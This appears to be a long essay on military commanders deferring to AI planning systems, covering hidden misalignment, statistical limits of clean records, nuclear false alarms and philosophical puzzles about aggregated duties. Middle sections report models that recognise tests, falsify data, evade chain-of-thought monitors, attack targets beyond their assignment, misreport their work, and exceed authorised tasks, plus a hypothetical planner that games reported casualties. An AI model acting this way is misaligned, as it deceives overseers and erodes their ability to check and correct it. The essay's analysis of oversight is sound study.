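An ordinary error usually shows up in the result, as when a column reaches a river, finds no bridge, and reports it. Misalignment can be harder to notice because it can make the results look better. For example, a system that lowers reported casualties by shifting deaths to hill villages where they aren't counted improves its own reputation.

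Suppose the system recommends a route through the hills that nobody on the staff would have considered. It may have combined weather, fuel and enemy radio traffic better than any staff could and found a route that is safer for everyone. Or the route may be safer only for the people who appear in the reports. An officer who could have written either plan would know what each one sacrifices, but an officer without that skill would see only a surprising route with a plausible justification in both cases.

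A good track record makes misalignment harder to notice. Officers are suspicious of a strange plan in the first month, but after two years in which strange plans mostly worked, they reasonably take strangeness as a sign that the system has detected something they missed. Automation bias may strengthen this habit, but a careful officer without that bias would learn the same lesson. The lesson is sound for ordinary planning, but it removes a clue that might have exposed a misaligned plan.

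Ordinary errors also tend to vary in direction, whereas a hidden aim pushes outcomes one way. In the running example, 400 people a year die because the AI's plan was worse than the staff's. If nearly all of them are farmers, the command has a reason to investigate, though the terrain might also explain the pattern. The pattern would not show up in any single plan or in a count that leaves out farmers.

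AI developers face a similar difficulty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of its models, software that monitors only a model's actions would probably catch highly destructive ones but can have trouble telling honest mistakes from subtle, deliberate misbehaviour. If a model does poor safety research, for example, the results alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back.

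### What a thousand clean decisions prove

A commander might reply that a hidden aim would have come to light by now. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record proves. Suppose the system has made 1,000 decisions, none of which served the wrong aim. Let *p* be the chance that any one decision serves the wrong aim, and assume that *p* is constant and the decisions are independent. The chance that *n* decisions in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

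The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the "rule of three", if 1,000 decisions include no misaligned plans, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such plans is about 3 in 1,000. A command that makes 1,000 decisions a year and averages three misaligned plans would still have a year with none about one time in twenty. If it averaged one, it would have such a year more than a third of the time.

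Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming to operate without any deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out, with this confidence, only an injury rate above about 3 per cent. The approximation holds when there are more than 30 cases.

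The bound is a poor guide to which of two options is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that using the rule for such comparisons can produce incoherent assessments. If the staff had planned 10,000 operations without a hidden aim, their bound would be 3 in 10,000, and the AI would look ten times riskier only because the command had used it for fewer decisions.

A best estimate of the failure rate, unlike a bound, also depends on what the commander believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available prior information, because supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice when no failures have occurred. After 1,000 decisions without a failure, one common starting point gives an average estimate of about 1 in 1,000, and another gives half that.

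The derivation also assumes that any failure would have been noticed. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of misaligned plans, 1,000 decisions count as only 400 fully checked ones, and the bound rises to 7.5 in 1,000. If they catch 20 per cent, it rises to 15 in 1,000, and if they catch none, the clean record is not evidence of alignment at all. As a staff loses the ability to check the AI, the record may stay clean but become weaker evidence each year.

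### Failures that appear only at high stakes

The assumption that *p* is the same in every decision is even more important. Suppose that 995 of the 1,000 decisions were routine and five were crises. The approximation doesn't work for only five cases, so we need the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the failure rate in crises. The system could therefore fail in nearly half of all crises without the record giving strong evidence of it. If the record included no crises, it would set no limit on how often the system would fail in one.

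Suppose the command first thought there was a one in twenty chance that the system had a hidden defect. If the defect would show in 1 per cent of routine decisions, the chance of a defective system making 1,000 clean ones would be about 1 in 23,000, so that record practically rules out the defect. If the defect appears only in a crisis, the system would make 1,000 clean routine decisions with or without it, so the command should still think the chance is one in twenty.

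Misalignment could plausibly occur mostly in rare cases. A system that minimises reported deaths would plan a supply run through empty country just as one that minimises deaths would. They would behave differently only where some deaths would go unreported. A system might also recognise tests or low-stakes cases and behave well only in those.

Ordinary errors can also cluster in unusual conditions. An article in Arab News on AI in war notes that a model trained on unrepresentative data may malfunction when conditions differ from its training. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, a deadline alone changed how one model behaved. A commander who wants to rely on a system's record in a crisis therefore needs a record from earlier crises, but a long one would require many crises, which she should hope to avoid.

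### Disagreement as a second instrument

A worse instrument can reveal a failure in a better one, provided that the same fault does not affect both. If a laboratory's good thermometer and its mediocre one usually differ by a degree but one morning differ by thirty, at least one of them has probably broken.

A staff's judgment can serve the same purpose. In the running example, the staff's plan and the AI's differ in all 1,000 decisions. Suppose the command follows the AI every time but keeps a record of the staff's plans, and finds that in 620 cases the AI's plan put villages in more danger than the staff's would have. If the differences were equally likely to go either way, the command would expect about 500 such cases, with a standard deviation of about 16. An officer could not have seen this tilt in any single plan, but it is clear from a year of plans.

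It still would not prove misalignment, since the hills may be safer and a better planner would then use them more often. But the command would know what to investigate without having overridden the AI once.

A rule of always deferring does not strictly forbid any of this, but in practice nobody will keep paying staff to write plans that nobody uses, so the readings will disappear. The readings also lose their value if officers see the AI's plan before writing their own, since they may then just repeat its reasoning.

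An officer's objection can be worth investigating even if it is not worth acting on. Investigating it afterwards takes hours of work but causes no deaths, so officers whose judgment is too weak to justify overriding the AI can still provide useful evidence.

### Petrov and the warnings that were false

The best-known case of a person disbelieving a machine's warning happened on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a new satellite network that watched for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight the computers reported one missile, then four more. Petrov judged the warnings false. No missiles arrived, and investigators later found that the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

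Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though it could not see beyond the horizon. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes his decision as largely a guess, made in less than five minutes. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so it is uncertain what would have happened if he had believed it. He later told the BBC, as quoted by Arab News, that if he had passed the report on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

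His reason for dismissing the warning, that the attack was too small, would not have applied to an earlier false alarm. On 9 November 1979, American displays showed a Soviet attack because software that simulated one had got into the live warning system. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the simulated attack had the unmistakable signs of an all-out strike. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 missiles and then called again to report 2,200, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

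Brzezinski did believe the warning. He was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* likewise says the alert was cancelled because separate satellites and radars showed no sign of attack. The check that worked that night was another set of sensors, and people helped by consulting it before acting.

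After more false alerts in 1980, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. The National Security Archive notes that the Stanford professor Scott Sagan was less confident. He thought that if an alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension, more nervous officials might have launched bombers or done something worse.

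Petrov was right, but a rule based on his example should be tested against other warnings. Such a rule might let an officer set aside a machine's warning if it seems wrong to her and nothing independent confirms it. The test should measure how often this would have led officers to dismiss a true warning. According to Phillips in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, American commands held 3,703 routine conferences about their displays between January 1979 and June 1980. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack, and five more that brought in higher-ranking officers to assess a threat.

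The rule would have produced no wrong overrides, because there was no real attack in that period. A rule of ignoring every warning would have done equally well, so these figures cannot show whether officers can tell true warnings from false ones.

On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft to an American officer. He assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor.

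A Petrov rule would do much more harm when applied to planning software, because when the AI's recommendation makes a difference, it is usually right. Suppose that officers in the running example override the 50 plans a year that trouble them most, and that their unease is unrelated to a plan's quality. Thirty overrides change nothing, 15 reject a better plan and lose 45 lives in total, and five reject a worse plan and save 20 in total, for a net loss of 25 lives a year. Whether the rule is worth that loss depends on how often it would stop something far worse.

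A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. Petrov overrode the system by waiting, and the step he was slow to support was irreversible. An officer could similarly demand independent confirmation before an irreversible step and defer to the AI in routine matters. Even then, waiting carries risks. Soviet strategy called for launching before American missiles landed, and a commander whose town is under shellfire loses people while she waits.

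### Models that recognise tests

An army could test the system for hidden aims in simulated crises, but the results mean little if the system can recognise a simulation and behaves differently in one.

General-purpose AI models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days examining a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. At one high reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. At its highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent.

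Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In one simulated research task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while another earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 on the falsification rate in that setting, which is an excellent result if the model would behave the same outside a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model was aware of being tested and little time was available.

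Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises, and in some runs the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. It had often considered that the environment might be fake, sometimes for good reasons. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, the results are weaker evidence that it is dangerous. The institute had not yet established how much this suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

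Developers can also read the reasoning that such models write out before they answer, known as a chain of thought, and use software to scan it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring has become less dependable. Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

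OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Both findings may be correct, but the earlier one makes this one harder to establish. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the company's monitoring software flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The software judged the models by their chains of thought, so Astra's fewer flags could reflect either better behaviour or less revealing reasoning.

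Astra also did better on tests that scored only what the models did. In exceptionally hard hacking exercises, for example, testers planted a forbidden shortcut that Sol attacked 55.4 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

These tests do not measure how a military planning system behaves. But Central Command has used a general-purpose model within Maven, and an army that builds its planning software on such a model may face the same difficulty. It would also have to rely on tests that others designed.

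### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

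The decision is evidence that testing can find misalignment before anyone outside the company relies on a model. Testers could observe the failures by comparing the model's account of its work with what it had done. That check would not catch a planning system that truthfully described a plan with the wrong aim.

The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A military command that judged it by the plans it completed might have seen it as an improvement. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the underlying model for later versions, and use further training that rewards correct behaviour. This training may remove the fault or only teach the model to behave correctly in situations like those in training.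 Apollo's difficulty with test recognition would make it hard to tell which had happened.

One version's good record is also weak evidence of how the next will perform. A command that updates its software every three months makes only 250 decisions with each version. If it restarts the count after every update, as it should after a substantial one, the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below 12 in 1,000.

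### Whether auditors and other AI systems could notice instead

The most promising reply is that commanders were never the right people to look for misalignment. An auditor could look for it without being able to plan better than the system. She could run the same 500 relief operations twice, changing only whether the reports count deaths in the hills. If the routes move towards the villages when the reports leave out those deaths, she has found the hidden aim, which no commander could do from one operation.

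Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might go further by detecting an aim before it affects any plan. OpenAI is still investigating monitoring based on a model's internal activity, and says its findings on Astra show the importance of audits that go beyond the chain of thought. The company also describes real uncertainty about whether it can remain confident in its monitoring as models improve.

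Audits also have limits. The auditor can test for the hill villages only if she thinks of them, and the system must not recognise that it is being tested. The UK institute acknowledged that its evaluations covered a small range of undesired behaviours, and Apollo had only three days for its tests.

Other AI systems could examine every plan, at any hour, for much longer than an officer could. Suppose each system misses 10 per cent of misaligned plans. If their mistakes are independent, two systems together miss 1 per cent and three miss 0.1 per cent. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all the systems share, two together miss about 5.3 per cent and ten still miss 5 per cent.

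Shared blind spots are a reasonable worry because developers often use related models to check one another. OpenAI, for example, used its earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking to check Astra's reasoning for signs that it was gaming its tests. Models from different companies may also have learned from similar data. The systems might influence one another too. In an OpenAI test designed to provoke models into following improper instructions on a simulated message board, Sol followed them 52 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

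People sometimes share the software's blind spots, as when both rely on an outdated record like the one in Minab. But an officer who learned to plan without the AI is less likely to share a fault that came from its training. Suppose she misses 60 per cent of misaligned plans, both inside and outside the machines' shared blind spot. Adding her to the two checking systems would cut their misses from about 5.3 to 3.2 per cent, which no number of additional similar systems could do.

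That 60 per cent is a generous assumption. Officers may be much worse at noticing a hidden aim in a plan than a misplaced bridge, and nobody has tested how many plans with hidden aims a military staff would catch. If long deference leaves officers unable to plan at all, they will catch almost none, and any hidden aim the machines share will go unnoticed.

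## Can every single deferral be required and the whole be wrong?

A command seems to have a duty not to defer to AI every time, because long deference can leave an army unable to plan without the AI or notice its faults. Yet an officer with only minutes to route a fuel convoy seems to have a duty to defer tonight, and another officer will be in the same position tomorrow. If each officer does her duty, the command will violate its own by deferring every time.

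### Whether separate duties combine

Write D₁ for deferring in the first of the year's 1,000 decisions, D₂ for deferring in the next, and so on up to D₁₀₀₀. Write O(X) for "the command ought to do X". Four claims all look plausible:

1. The command ought to defer in each decision: O(D₁), O(D₂) and so on, up to O(D₁₀₀₀).
2. It ought not to defer in all of them: O(not all of D₁ to D₁₀₀₀).
3. Separate duties combine: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
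4. "Ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

If duties combine, it cannot be true both that each deferral is required and that deferring every time is wrong. A thousand duties to defer would combine into one duty to defer all 1,000 times. Adding a duty not to defer every time would create a duty to defer every time and also not to, which is impossible.

The *agglomeration principle* is the claim that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied it in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) because he believed that moral conflicts are real. Fives (2024) explains the issue with Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon ought to sacrifice her and ought not to. If duties combine, he ought to do both, and since he can't, one of the two duties can't hold. Williams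 conceded that this follows from agglomeration and "ought implies can", and he rejected agglomeration so that both duties could hold.

Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that moral conflicts are possible but finds this remedy too crude, because most duties do combine. Someone who ought to pay the rent and ought to feed the dog ought to do both. Beirlaen would let duties combine as long as the result respects "ought implies can". Under a restriction of this kind, the command's duty not to defer every time can be combined with the duties to defer in any 999 decisions, but not in all 1,000. Logic alone cannot determine which decision should be the exception.

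Denying agglomeration makes the four claims consistent but doesn't help the command much, because it still has 1,001 duties and cannot fulfil them all. The conflict also differs from Agamemnon's, because the command is able to defer 1,000 times. Only the consequences of doing so could make it wrong, so the next step is to count them.

### When weighing each case gives the right total

Let V(*n*) be the net number of lives saved after *n* deferrals, with later deaths from systemic costs subtracted. The effect of 1,000 deferrals is the sum of the effects of each one:

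V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)]

If the total is negative, at least one of the terms in brackets must be negative. A single decision-maker who counts every consequence on one scale therefore can't find that each deferral saves lives on balance while all of them together lead to more deaths. The puzzle can arise only if the count is incomplete.

A series of required deferrals will not be wrong as a whole if each causes the same expected later harm and the command counts that harm. Suppose each deferral saves 0.5 lives now and causes an expected 0.2 deaths later. Each saves 0.3 lives on balance, and 1,000 of them save 300. If each instead causes an expected 0.6 later deaths, it loses 0.1 lives on balance, and an officer who weighs the case properly will refuse the first one.

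Weighing each case separately fails if the decision-maker leaves out some of the people harmed. Suppose that ten commands draw their planners from one staff college, and that each deferral saves 0.5 lives in the command that makes it but weakens the college enough that every command loses 0.06 lives. A commander who counts only her own losses sees a net gain of 0.44 lives per deferral. If all ten commands defer 1,000 times, each saves 500 lives and loses 600. The commanders could have avoided this by counting the losses in all ten commands, which come to 0.6 lives per deferral, more than the 0.5 saved.

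It also fails if officers treat a tiny risk as zero. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If many components in many reactors each have that chance of causing a catastrophe every day, the engineers will soon have run the risk a million times and should expect a disaster. Suppose each deferral saved half a life but added a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which is one expected death. An officer who rounded that chance down to zero would believe that 1,000 deferrals over a year had saved 500 lives, when the expected result was a net loss of 500.

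### A cost that arrives all at once

Suppose instead that deference does no lasting harm until the AI settles more than 700 of the 1,000 decisions, whether by standing order or because officers defer case by case. Past that point, too few planners get enough practice to stay competent and train successors, which leads to 800 expected deaths. That total does not grow with further deferrals, and deferring less afterward does not prevent the deaths.

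| Decisions left to the AI | Lives saved by its plans | Later deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| 701 | 350.5 | 800 | −449.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 800 | −300 |

The best course is to stop after 700 deferrals. The 701st looks like the others and also saves half a life on average, but it triggers the 800 deaths. After that, each further deferral does save half a life on average, because the 800 deaths will happen anyway. A command that has passed the threshold can reduce its net loss only by continuing to defer, and deferring in all 299 remaining cases cuts that loss from 449.5 lives to 300. Its officers will be right to defer in each of those cases, even though the year as a whole will still be a disaster.

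A commander who knew where the threshold was would refuse the 701st deferral by weighing the lives it would save against the deaths it would cause, but in practice nobody will know. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to come at any point between the 601st and the 900th deferral. Each deferral in that range has a 1 in 300 chance of triggering 800 deaths, an expected loss of about 2.7 lives, so she should stop after the 600th. She saves 300 lives, 50 fewer than if she had known where the threshold was.

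The less the officer knows about where the threshold is, the weaker this reason for stopping becomes. If it could be anywhere in a range of 1,600 decisions, each deferral loses half a life in expectation, as much as it saves. If the range is wider, each deferral saves more than it loses in expectation, and so does deferring throughout. An officer who is uncertain about the threshold can therefore count the risk of crossing it as a steady expected loss from each deferral. The danger comes from officers who ignore that loss because they are uncertain.

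### The self-torturer

Counting in this way assumes that gains and losses share one scale, but they may not in a famous puzzle about rational choice. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a person who wears a device that passes electric current through her body. The device has 1,001 settings, according to the blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011). Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, but she can tell distant ones apart, and some settings cause excruciating pain.

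In Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), the self-torturer gets $100,000 for each step up and can never go back down. Each step seems worth taking because she becomes much richer and feels no difference. If she takes them all, she will be in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to end it.

The command is in a similar position. It gains something definite each time it defers, no single deferral noticeably weakens the staff, and going back is hard. But the self-torturer trades her own comfort for her own money, whereas a command trades some people's lives for others'. If deaths now and deaths later count equally, the command can measure its gains and losses on a common scale, which she can't do. She also knows exactly what the later settings are like when she chooses, but an army can't briefly try complete dependence and then return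 to where it was.

One reply to the puzzle is that the self-torturer is wrong to think neighbouring settings are equally painful. Tenenbaum and Raffman report a proposal by Arntzenius and McCarthy, in which she tries the settings many times and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. The difference is evidence that the second hurts more, so she should take it into account and eventually stop raising the setting. An army can use the same method. One deferral makes no visible difference to a staff, but yearly tests with planted errors could show a decline in its ability to catch mistakes.

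Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Because each choice is identical to the last, standard rational choice theory allows only two consistent policies, always smoking or never smoking. They find this hard to believe, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems rational. If each deferral carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of national defeat, a government might accept one but refuse 1,000, whose combined chance is about 9.5 per cent. A government that minimised expected deaths could not treat the two differently. Whether the smoker is a good model for the command therefore depends on whether a government may refuse a large total risk for reasons other than the expected number of deaths.

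Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution concerns what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of writing is necessary, since an author who read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon would still finish. But an author who chose the newspaper every time would never write the book. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The project requires the author to write often enough, and permits her to write at a given moment even if she would rather do something else.

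Keeping a staff competent looks like a vague project. No single plan determines whether the staff stays competent, but it will lose its competence if the command hands every plan to the AI. On this view, the command must let its officers plan often enough, and it may let them plan on any particular occasion even if the AI would do better. Tenenbaum and Raffman think, however, that the self-torturer should take the money if she will only ever face one step, and an officer borrowed for a single night should likewise defer to the AI.

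The permission to put a long-term project ahead of the better choice in the moment is much more troubling in war. An author who works on her book gives up a pleasant hour, but an officer who plans a relief column without deferring to an AI, to keep her staff in practice, exposes other people to greater danger. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that the permission does not apply when someone must act now to save a loved one from a burning building. For the soldiers in the column, nearly every planning decision is a case of that kind. So their solution explains how a pattern of choices can be wrong even if no single choice is, but it does not justify exposing the soldiers to that danger.

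Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the solution fails even for the self-torturer and does not extend to most vague projects. The post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) denies that people's aims are vague, because a person wants as little pain as possible and prefers a better book to a worse one, so each step makes things slightly better or worse. If that is right, the self-torturer again faces small differences that add up, and so does the command.

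Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. Michael Bratman defends a similar view, arguing that if she abandons her plan to stop at setting 25, she can expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person could simply stop at 26. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers both approaches incomplete.

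Bratman's expectation is more plausible for an institution than for a rational individual. A headquarters that breaks its limit of 700 for one urgent convoy will face an equally urgent convoy the next morning, with fewer practised planners and a precedent for breaking the limit. An army that replaces its commanders every two years may also behave like Tenenbaum and Raffman's amnesiac self-torturer, because each new commander takes the staff she inherits as normal. The self-torturer has forgotten the earlier steps and expects no more of them, so he seems reasonable each time he turns the dial, although he ends up in agony.

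### Harmless torturers and well-meaning brigades

Adding up small effects also assumes that one person makes all the decisions. But in Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any victim to notice. Together they cause severe pain. It would be absurd to say that none of them does wrong, and Parfit blames the absurdity on the assumption that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects. He argues that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

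Like each torturer's press of the button, each act of deference adds too little to the total loss for anyone to notice. But pressing the button does no good to anyone, so the torturers should all stop at once. If every officer stopped deferring, 500 more people would die each year, so a command has to find out how much deference is too much.

Parfit (1988) later withdrew the appeal to sets of acts in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, and held that the effects of single acts are enough. Each torturer does wrong because the thousand tiny increases in pain he causes add up to a great deal of suffering. Parfit also asks whether it matters that other people act too. He imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button once on a day when lightning, rather than the torturers, has already half-primed the machines. The victims feel the same, so Parfit thinks the objection to pressing it is the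 same. If he is right, the harm done by one more deferral depends on how weak the staff already is, not on whether earlier deferrals, budget cuts or an influenza outbreak weakened it.

The draft is most useful when people act separately but can reach a better result only together. Suppose ten brigades each make 100 of the year's 1,000 decisions, and the threshold of 700 applies to the whole army. If all ten defer every time, the net loss is 300 lives. If only one brigade goes back to planning for itself, the army still makes 900 deferrals, and that brigade loses another 50 people without preventing the 800 deaths. If all ten cut their deferrals to 70 each, the army saves 350 lives, which is 650 better than when they always defer.

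Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. People in the brigades' position stand on a lower peak. None of them can get higher by moving alone, but together they could reach the summit. Each acts rightly, given what the others will do, yet together they act wrongly. He sees no contradiction in this, just as there is none in saying that people who are each weak may be strong together. Agglomeration concerns the duties of a single agent, so it doesn't apply to these ten.

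He adds that only individuals deserve blame, so if each brigade commander is blameless, the group deserves none. But the general above them can improve the outcome herself by ordering all ten to cut their deferrals, so she may deserve blame if she doesn't.

### The tyranny of small decisions

Many small choices, each sensible, can produce a large result that nobody chose and few people want, sometimes because nobody considers their combined effect. The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named this problem in *The tyranny of small decisions*. According to Living Economics, an educational website, one of his examples is the decline of American railways. After heavy investment in roads and air travel, travellers chose between the car, the plane and the train one journey at a time. They might have chosen a different mix of transport if comparable money had been available for the railways, but nobody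 asked them to choose between whole transport systems.

Officers are in the same position as the travellers. Each one chooses the better plan for tonight, and no one asks her whether the army should still have a planning staff in ten years. In the threshold example, the larger question is whether to leave 700 decisions to the AI and keep a competent staff, or leave all 1,000 to it and lose the staff. Those two options differ by 650 lives, but the difference doesn't show up in any single decision.

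Unlike markets, armies have people in charge who can decide how much human control to keep overall. A ministry that sets budgets and staff numbers can directly compare a future of full deference with one in which humans keep control, so if small decisions settle the matter, somebody has neglected to decide it. Living Economics notes that governments often fail to offer voters the right large choices, because of special interests or a lack of foresight. A ministry that hears mainly from companies selling planning software may fail in the same way. But a ministry might also compare both futures and choose full deference, so the outcome is not necessarily bad just because nobody chose it.

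### Whether the single duty ever held

One diagnosis is that the officer never had a duty to defer, because her count of half a life left out the deferral's contribution to later deaths. The argument for deference holds only if nothing outweighs the lives saved, and Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk has a similar exception for means that make the world worse. On this diagnosis, the first of the four claims is false, and officers can solve the puzzle by ordinary weighing, provided they weigh everything.

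Whether each deferral is required depends largely on how the systemic deaths are divided among the deferrals. An even split of 800 deaths over 1,000 deferrals gives 0.8 each, which is more than the half a life each one saves. But that would forbid all the deferrals, including the first 700, which would save 350 lives. Parfit shows what is wrong with such averages using a case in which four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners. If a fifth joins in, an even split credits her with saving 20 lives, although the miners would have survived without her and she could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Each act should instead be judged by the difference it makes.

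By that standard, the first 700 deferrals do no extra harm, the 701st causes the loss of 800 lives, and the rest do no extra harm. The diagnosis works well when harm builds up steadily, and when a single command can estimate how close it is to a threshold. It does not explain the case of the ten brigades, because once the others have deferred 900 times, no brigade's deferrals add any systemic harm. Each commander still has a duty to defer when all the harms are counted, yet the army ends up 650 lives worse off than it could have been.

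A field commander who accepts this diagnosis may override the AI for the sake of the army's future, but only if deferring this time would do more harm than it prevents. She will rarely have a sound estimate of this, and an officer who dislikes taking advice from software could always cite the army's future as a reason to override it. If she guesses wrong, people in her column die for a benefit that may never come. Heads of state and their ministries can better judge the combined effect of many deferrals, so on this diagnosis they owe their commanders an estimate of the systemic harm a deferral does.

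### Whether the duty gives way to a rule

Another diagnosis is that the officer's duty to defer is real, but a policy-level duty overrides it. An ambulance service might keep one crew in reserve for a major accident. A dispatcher with a patient waiting would otherwise have to send that crew, but she should not do so while the service has a good reason for its reserve. Similarly, an army might reserve 300 decisions a year for human planners, losing about 150 lives to avoid 800 deaths. In a reserved decision, an officer should follow the rule even though the AI's plan is probably better.

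This explains both halves of the puzzle. Without the rule, the officer would be right to defer, but the rule binds the officer to a limit that takes account of all 1,000 decisions. This also works for the ten brigades, because a general can give each of them the same limit.

The obvious objection is that breaking the rule once is often harmless. Suppose the army will finish the year with 690 deferrals, and an officer faces a reserved decision in which the AI's route is much safer. Deferring would save lives and leave the army below the threshold. Insisting on the rule here looks like caring more about the rule than about the people it protects. On Parfit's later view, she should break the rule unless doing so affects what others do.

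One answer is that she seldom knows that her breach is harmless. She cannot see the other brigades' totals, other officers will have convoys as urgent as hers, and the limit will not hold if they all make the same exception. This answer would fail in an army that counts deferrals accurately and shows every officer the running total. There the rule would need another defence, or an official who can grant exceptions. The rule must also keep the staff competent. If planning 300 operations a year would not do that, the army would be giving up 150 lives for nothing, and officers would again have a duty to defer.

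Under this diagnosis, a field commander may not reserve decisions for her brigade on her own initiative. If her brigade alone made 30 more decisions itself, it would lose about 15 lives and prevent none of the deaths beyond the threshold. Where no rule exists, she should defer and press her superiors to make one. Parfit's 1984 account similarly holds that someone who did the best she could alone may still have failed if she could have persuaded the group to do better. The main duty lies with the head of state, who can set a limit for everyone and is responsible if there is none.

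### Whether the conflict is a true dilemma

On Williams's approach, neither duty cancels the other. An officer who plans for herself in a reserved decision wrongs the soldiers she exposes to extra danger, and an army that defers every time wrongs the people who will die once it can no longer plan. On this view, if a driver dies on a route the army had reason to think was worse, the family may reasonably want more than to be told that the policy saves lives overall.

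The difficulty with calling this a dilemma is that it makes wrongdoing unavoidable. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought, even if perhaps nobody ever has. The family's complaint is also weak evidence of a dilemma, because the ambulance service could owe the patient who waited an apology and help even if it was right to keep the crew in reserve. Unlike Agamemnon, an army may be able to avoid the conflict, if its planners can stay competent without making worse decisions for real columns.

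The diagnosis doesn't help a field commander choose a plan, though it would explain why she might feel guilty whichever one she signed. It has clearer implications for a head of state. If she can foresee the conflict of duties and lets it arise, she is partly responsible for the wrongs her officers then cannot avoid.

Of the three diagnoses, the one on which the duty to defer gives way to a rule covers the most cases, but only because even full case-by-case accounting sometimes misses the systemic harms. Where a single command bears steady harms, honest accounting is enough. The dilemma diagnosis adds an important point about what armies owe the people whom a justified rule makes worse off, but it gives no reason to think that no justified rule exists.

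### Acting on what the army will in fact do

So far the threshold example has assumed that the army could stop at 700. It might not, and philosophers disagree about whether a person's own predictable failures change what she ought to do. In Jackson and Pargetter's example, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. Declining falls in between, because the editor could then ask someone else. He could write the review if he accepted, but he wouldn't.

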